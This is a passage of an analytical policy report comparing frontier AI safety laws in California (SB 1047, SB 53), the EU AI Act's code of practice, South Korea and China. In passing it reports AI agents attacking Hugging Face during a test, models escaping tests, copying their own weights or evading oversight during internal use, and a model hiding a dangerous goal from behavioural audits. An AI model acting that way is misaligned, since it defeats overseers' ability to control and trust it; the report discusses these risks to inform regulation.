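Amendments made the bill less strict before it reached the governor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a March version that would have created a state body to oversee frontier model development. In August, Wiener dropped this body, the Frontier Model Division, along with criminal penalties for perjury in developers' filings. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions on 19 and 22 August, days before the final votes.

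The Board of Frontier Models, however, was still in the bill when it passed. Its nine members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and someone from the AI industry, but none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. By 2027, and every year after, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds, issued binding rules for audits and published guidance on preventing critical harm, all subject to the board's approval. On the temporary-phase view, we would expect a body much like this one to update the rules as the state learned more.

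### Which duties were new

Only part of SB 1047 covered commitments that large AI companies had already made, although Wiener described the bill as a way to codify them, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Precedent by August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety protocol and testing | Yes, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
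| Protection of model weights | Yes, in Anthropic's policy among others |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Partial: Anthropic had pledged not to deploy without adequate safeguards, but judged their adequacy itself |
| Full shutdown capability | No clear precedent as a public commitment |
| Annual audit under state rules | None, though some companies invited outside testers |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | None among developers' frameworks, but Executive Order 14110 had called for similar checks |

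SB 1047 evidently copied its customer checks from Biden's order, which had told Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign customers who bought American cloud computing through resellers abroad. The order listed the details to collect, including credit card numbers, virtual currency wallets, email addresses and internet addresses. SB 1047 has nearly the same list, in much the same words, but applied it to any customer renting enough computing power. This shows that states could build on each other's rules as well as on company practice.

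### Where the companies stood

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including removing the Frontier Model Division and penalties imposed before any harm. After the August amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from publishing model weights.

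The supporters included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign. Wiener's amendments suggest that a cooperative developer could win concessions, as the ratification view predicts. But the companies were divided over the bill, and OpenAI and Google opposed it even though its central duty, a written safety protocol, resembled the frameworks they had already published.

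Critics objected mostly to the new features. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point to the liability for harms, the shutdown capability and the customer checks.

### Newsom's veto and the replies

Newsom was willing to regulate AI. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, counted 38 AI bills that reached him at the end of the 2024 session. Before deciding on SB 1047, he had signed eight of them, on subjects such as deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering.

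In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller specialised models that were just as dangerous could escape it, he argued, giving the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

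Wiener replied that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left the most powerful companies without binding restrictions. The bill also addressed part of Newsom's case by having a state agency revise the compute threshold every year, so the rules could have kept pace to some extent. Newsom's point about deployment carries less weight for weapons, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever they use it. But he was right about smaller models. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost, so the law would not have covered a cheap, dangerous model unless someone had made it by further training a covered one.

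SB 1047's focus on large models was probably not Newsom's main objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which was confined even more closely to the largest developers. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He could reasonably have thought that a disclosure law does less damage than a ban if it misses some dangerous models, but then the severity of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to him than its coverage.

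### How the debate turned to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, and published its final report in June 2025.

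It faced a problem that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes in Bengio's terms. Safeguards based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Disclosure rules help with this problem because a state that does not yet know which tests work can still require companies to show what they do. Singer and Phillips-Robins call such measures "evidence-generating". Singer had helped to design this approach as a lead writer of the working group's report.

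Wiener rebuilt his legislation around this idea. The version of SB 53 before the committee in July 2025 required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but set no standards for their plans. The committee then proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, a capability that SB 1047 would have required.

The working group had favoured third-party assessments as well as companies' own accounts, so the committee proposed annual audits of whether developers were complying with their own protocols. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

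### A second attempt or a retreat

The ratification view explains well which duties survived. The written protocol, which companies already had, became the core of SB 53. The ban on release, the shutdown duty, the customer checks and the audits had less precedent or none, and SB 53 dropped them all.

A defender of the temporary-phase view can answer that the dropped duties were also the most expensive and the hardest to justify on the evidence available in 2024. A cautious legislator who didn't care about pleasing the companies might have dropped the same ones. This history offers little evidence on whether the ban and the shutdown duty were dropped out of caution or to please the companies.

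The removal of the audits is harder to explain as caution. The audits would have checked only whether companies kept their own promises, would not have begun for years, and would have produced some of the evidence Newsom had complained was missing. Their removal is better evidence for the ratification view than the veto is, though cost or doubts about the auditors could still have played a part.

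The legislature passed a demanding bill on its first attempt, with three-quarters of the Senate in favour, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A general theory of how AI laws come about should not rest heavily on that one veto. Had Newsom signed the bill, California would have enacted a ban on unreasonably risky releases about a year after the first company framework. The board would have followed in 2026, with the first updated rules due by 1 January 2027, and it would now be much harder to argue that developers still decide the substance of the rules.

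If the lighter law was a step towards a stronger one, the duties it left out should return as the evidence improves. Shutdown powers returned in November 2026, more than two years after the veto, but only in Californian proposals.

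## Rules outside the United States: the European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union had a binding law on catastrophic risk before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its AI Act, enacted in June 2024, covers both present harms, such as biased hiring systems, and the dangers of the most capable models, so European legislators never left either subject entirely to the companies. But the Act describes the duties for those models in a few broad phrases, and a separate code of practice supplies the detail. Under the code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

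### Who has to comply, and with what

The Act addresses "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk. It means risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Negotiators agreed on special duties for these models in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic published the first company framework.

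The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and SB 1047. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The European threshold therefore covered about six times as many models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 would miss such models.

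The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

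### From four duties to a procedure

The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it by other means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out ten commitments on systemic risk in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. They note that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

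A signatory starts by writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. While developing a model, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as set amounts of training computation. It must then fully assess the model before releasing it.

For the risk of biological weapons, the developer would describe how someone might use the model in an attack, test the model for the relevant abilities, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would compare the result with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests had missed something or the safeguards failed. If the risk was too high, it would add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

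When the developer decides to go ahead, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all the test results needed to understand the risk. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see the raw material as well as the company's account of it. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

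The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

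The security rules are unusually specific about which attackers a signatory must plan for. It must plan for thieves inside the company and for an outside group about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros to spend. It may choose to defend against stronger attackers, such as states.

### What developers still decide

The code is much less specific about how dangerous a model may be. For each of the main risks, signatories must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

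Suppose two signatories have equally capable models, but one sets its limit at the point where a model gives a novice any measurable help in making a pathogen, and the other at the point where a model can guide a novice through the whole process. If both models give measurable help but can't guide the whole process, the first company must add safeguards before release, while the second may release immediately. Both could be following the code as long as each can justify its limit to the AI Office.

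| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which models the duties cover | The Act, through the 10^25 presumption and the AI Office's power to designate others |
| Which risks a developer must assess | The code names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others |
| How much risk is acceptable | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
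| Which tests and safeguards to use | Mostly the developer, but the tests must be at least state of the art |
| When to report an incident | The code |
| Whether outsiders must evaluate the model | The code, with exceptions |

The requirement to be "state of the art" limits this freedom. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, which they define as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of these models and which would let the industry set its own standard. One company or university laboratory that invents a better test can therefore raise the standard for everyone. This works less well for the limits themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks were weak on this point, so the AI Office has no strong example to hold other companies to.

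A signatory can also rewrite its framework. It must explain the change to the AI Office, send in the new version within five business days of approving it, and keep the framework at least state of the art. Anthropic had signed the code before it weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, and the code's rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk still applied. Anthropic would decide what counted as unacceptable, but a regulator can now ask it to defend that decision.

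### Who wrote the code

Independent experts wrote the code, rather than the companies or the Commission's officials. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that 13 of them drew up the whole code. Nine led the work on the safety chapter, including Bengio, the AI policy specialist Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine say that the Commission appointed them and that they revised the text over nine months after hearing from developers, civil society and other experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

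The experts clearly built on company practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published the same sequence of a written framework, capability tiers, tests and matching safeguards. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by University of Oxford researchers that found a great deal of alignment between company frameworks and the code. Developers could also comment on the drafts, but it is hard to tell how much their comments changed. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final text had ten. The drafters were trying to simplify the document, so some of that reduction probably came from merging commitments.

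The companies objected most to outside evaluation. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, and industry representatives complained that the code went further than the law. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The final code kept the requirement but narrowed it. Developers must use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they can't find a suitable evaluator. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

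Some other duties went beyond what any leading developer had promised. For example, no framework in SaferAI's study guaranteed outside evaluators the freedom to publish. Under the code, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the same safety exception. It may not retaliate against them for responsible publication and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

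The code also sets stricter requirements for a company's internal checks. Signatories must make someone responsible for monitoring how the company manages risk and someone responsible for giving the board assurance about it. The code recommends giving the monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. In the same study, the median company scored 0% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. Some companies may already have had these arrangements without publishing them, so the study shows only that the written commitments were new.

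These additions are hard to explain if lawmakers could only ratify existing practice. They are stronger evidence for the temporary-phase view than the date of the Act, because a state-appointed body required things that companies had not offered. There is less evidence that the companies behave differently as a result. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push them towards safer practices, but it appeared only two days after the code was published, too early to know whether it would.

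### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on safety, transparency and copyright. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

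xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). For xAI, then, the rules on catastrophic risk were easier to accept than the rules on disclosure and copyright. That fits the ratification view. But Elon Musk had also supported SB 1047, which was much stricter, so he may simply have favoured regulation of this kind.

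Companies that sign the code also keep a say in how the Commission applies it. They belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help the Commission apply the code consistently.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now punish a company that breaks its duties under the Act. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage is the larger figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

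The Commission can also demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model if the developer's answers are inadequate, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could therefore act against a model that the developer had judged acceptable.

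The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The often-repeated figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor guide to how many were asked about catastrophic risk. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were among the recipients.

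It is not entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Under the rules for models, the Commission can require documents. The recipients of the safety questions replied, so nobody had to establish whether they were obliged to.

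A more serious dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the European market. This broad reading could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

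The code covers a model's development as well as its release. On the official's reading, a signatory that took a reckless risk during a test would break a promise in the code but might not break the law unless something went wrong outside the laboratory. This is an awkward gap in rules against loss of control, because a developer may lose control of a model before releasing it.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the office had asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.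 She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If so, some reporting deadlines will start late, because they run only from when a company finds out about an incident.

Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible. The AI Office may not have the staff for them. When the code came out, its drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A regulator with too few experts can read a company's report but will struggle to show that the company set its limit in the wrong place.

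### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a system for managing safety incidents. Before the Act took effect, a draft of the implementing decree put the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and the government planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines. These plans are weak evidence of what binds developers now, but if the government kept to them, the Act would have covered few models in 2026 and led to no fines that year. South Korea would then be an early example of a state that had begun to regulate AI safety but was not yet enforcing its own standard.

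### Which Chinese measures bind

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first company framework. A developer whose model could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can therefore keep a model off the market, a stronger power than American states have gained over frontier models. But the assessment mainly addresses present harms and political control, including core socialist values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability.

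*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of other measures. Most of those that deal directly with catastrophic risk are not binding.

| Measure | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Internet regulator | Yes | Not the main subject |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | State | Yes | General provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risk |
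| Security standard for generative AI (2025) | State standards system | Recommended | Mostly other harms, in 31 categories |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Standards committee and national cyber-emergency team | No | Names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| Safety commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Companies, through state-backed bodies | No | Mentions misuse in "frontier fields" |
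| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

The Shanghai framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that a model needs stronger protection and more oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on the model's development or release. The laboratory and Concordia AI, which wrote the framework, are a non-profit and a social enterprise rather than ordinary commercial developers. They offered it as an example for companies to adopt.

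The companies' own commitments are vaguer. Seventeen firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it has not published the results.

In China, the state and bodies close to it wrote more of the measures on catastrophic risk than developers did. The state's emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring the red lines. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, and the binding rules still fell well short of that.

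### Was the split mainly American?

The division of labour was partly American, because the leading developers, most of them in the United States, had been writing detailed rules against catastrophe for two years before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The European Union legislated on present harms and catastrophic risk together. It has since postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, so by late 2026 it could enforce its rules on frontier models but not those duties. China's binding rules concentrated on present harms, as in the United States, but companies were not the main authors of its rules on catastrophic risk.

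The European bill became law, but it required less than SB 1047, California's failed bill. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. California's legislature voted to require a shutdown capability and to place duties on companies that rent out computing power, neither of which negotiators in Brussels ever seriously considered.

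By then, neither the United States, the European Union nor China had enacted a binding rule that fixed how dangerous a model's abilities may become before its developer must stop. Lobbying could explain this in the United States and Europe, where the same few companies advised legislators. It is a poor explanation for China, where American developers have little influence. Chinese officials may have had their own reasons for sparing domestic companies, but it is also likely that regulators did not know where to set the limit, and the companies were not much better at it. If that is the main reason, states may start setting the thresholds themselves once the science improves, and their reliance on developers so far is weaker evidence of industry control than it looks.

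## California's SB 53: how much of the law was already company practice

By the time California legislated on catastrophic risk in September 2025, the leading developers had been publishing safety frameworks for two years, and lawmakers knew from Newsom's veto what he would refuse to sign. SB 53 is therefore the best single test of the ratification view. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly supports that view, with a finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an "industry best practice". Lawmakers added that they were making reporting compulsory because not every company's was consistent or sufficient.

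That finding accounts for the law's central duty. The other duties have more varied origins, and several had no clear precedent in company practice.

### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

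A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework and report on catastrophic risk. Smaller developers need only report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

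The fines also apply only to large developers, according to the act's full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a frontier model, fail to report a critical incident and face no fine under the act.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The single-incident requirement narrows the definition a good deal, since 2,000 unrelated thefts of $1 million each would not meet the threshold even though they total $2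 billion. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

### The duties one by one

The table compares the law's six main duties with what leading developers did before 2025.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must comply | Practice before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Several developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks, but Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until 2025 |
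| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; only large ones must include risk assessments | Several developers, in their system cards or model cards |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | No clear precedent |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All frontier developers | No clear precedent |
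| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also provide an anonymous channel | Partial: Anthropic promised staff an anonymous channel in October 2024 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also about compliance with their frameworks | No comparable company rule, though general law already prohibited deceptive business practices |

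None of SB 53's six duties was already universal practice among developers. Several leading developers were carrying out two of them, and at least one had partly adopted a third. The other three had no clear precedent in company practice.

Of the law's requirements, the transparency report is the closest to what companies already did. A developer can meet this duty by putting the required information in a system card or model card, which companies were already publishing with their models. OpenAI had released one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, observes that the law formalises what a few developers such as Anthropic did voluntarily and compels others to disclose more. She cites xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing, as a company that lagged.

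The summaries of internal use are a larger addition. A company's staff may work with a new model for months before its public release, and a model that could evade its developer's oversight might do so then. The law requires large developers to cover this danger in their frameworks and report on it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The nearest precedent is Biden's executive order, under which companies sent red-team results to the federal government, so the requirement probably comes more from an earlier federal rule than from company practice.

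Deadlines for reporting incidents also had a government precedent. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours, and SB 53 gives them 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger.

At least one leading company had been moving away from protecting whistleblowers. Tran recalls that OpenAI faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them from criticising it, even over public information. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. It also changes the burden of proof in court, which a company policy could not have done. If an employee sues and shows that such a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

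So the ratification view is too strong if it means that nearly every duty in SB 53 began with the companies. It is more accurate for the duties that directly affect how safe a model is, because testing for dangerous abilities and attaching safeguards to them came from company frameworks. The duties without a precedent mostly concern telling the state and the public about the risks.

### Who wanted the law, and what they removed

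A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors of the bill, all advocacy groups rather than developers: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it, warning of duplicated reporting and harm to innovation, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. The opposition is a problem for the ratification view, since companies have little reason to fight a law that only requires what they already do.

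The late amendments fit the view better. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. These changes weakened the bill where it went beyond what companies were doing, but left the published framework, its most familiar element, in place.

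The companies' reactions changed too. Jacobs (2025) reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that legislators worked with the governor's office and major companies to address some of the industry's concerns. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI was encouraged that it might fit with future federal rules, and Meta called it a constructive step. Trade groups remained opposed. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

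SB 53 is a mixed case because campaigners proposed it and companies then helped to soften it. Developers didn't write the bill, but they appear to have influenced how far it went beyond their own practice.

### How the developer sets its own limits

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including security for unreleased model weights, incident response and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. On the wording alone, a developer that never used outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

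SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets no capability threshold of its own.

In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes as the policy document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with different safeguards for each tier. The legislature didn't set the number of tiers or the capabilities that would place a model in each.

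Developers also have some discretion over when they report and what they publish. They describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. They may submit their summaries of internal risk on another "reasonable schedule" instead of every three months. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

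From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department can only advise, whereas the board proposed in SB 1047 could have approved binding rules. In November 2026 an expert group convened by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

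### Changing the rules, and breaking them

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't need permission for the change, and the new version doesn't have to be as strict as the old one. Signatories of the European code, by contrast, must keep their frameworks at least state of the art.

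Under SB 53, a company that finds a finished model has crossed one of its thresholds could raise the threshold, release the model under the revised rule and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment at release and avoid misleading statements, so observers would probably notice. They could criticise the decision, but the law gives the state no clear power to reverse it.

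SB 53 adds a legal duty for companies to follow the version of their own safety framework in force. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own policy faced mainly embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can sue it. In this respect SB 53 goes further than SB 1047, whose penalties depended on actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, because failing to follow a framework is a violation even if nobody is hurt.

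But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to breach, unlike a promise to run a particular test before every release. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has two documents, having kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the one it published in May. If courts accept that the documents are separate, the duty to comply may not cover the companies' better-known promises.

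### What a violation costs

Penalties depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large. For a company with $20 billion, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

A developer could commit several violations, and the act doesn't say exactly how to count them. But 200 violations, each fined at the maximum, would cost the company with $20 billion in revenue only 1% of that revenue. Under the original cap of $10 million, a single violation could have cost it up to 0.05%. The European Union can fine a company of the same size up to $600 million for breaking the AI Act.

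A fine under SB 53 is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer by itself. A court ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules could hurt it more with customers and investors than the fine would. But that requires a lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring for most violations, although employees can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

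### A barrier to backsliding, or a promise nobody checks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. The company argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful, and that a common legal duty would reduce that temptation. If every large developer has to publish its tests, a careful company loses less by publishing its own. Jacobs reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the law provided "real accountability".

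The argument is sound for disclosure but weaker for safeguards, because SB 53 lets a company lower them as long as it explains why. Anthropic provided an early example in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop unsafe training. It explained its reasons, although the law's 30-day rule may not have applied to the change, because its voluntary policy was separate from its compliance framework.

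Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law lacks systematic verification. It quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. It still concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

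The statute supports the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation more than it supports the word "verify". The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and whistleblowers can alert the attorney general. But SB 53 gives no agency a routine power to inspect a developer, repeat its tests or see the evidence behind a summary. The attorney general can gather evidence for a lawsuit, and developers' duty to keep unredacted documents would help, but the attorney general first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

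Outside audits would help only up to a point. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests alone cannot verify some safety claims. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing produces the same results as one without such a goal. An auditor would need access to the model's internal workings, and the methods for interpreting them are still immature. Of the seven main laws and policies Seth and Sankarapu compare, SB 53 is the only one they place in their worst category, where the law assumes evidence that requires access independent evaluators do not yet routinely have.

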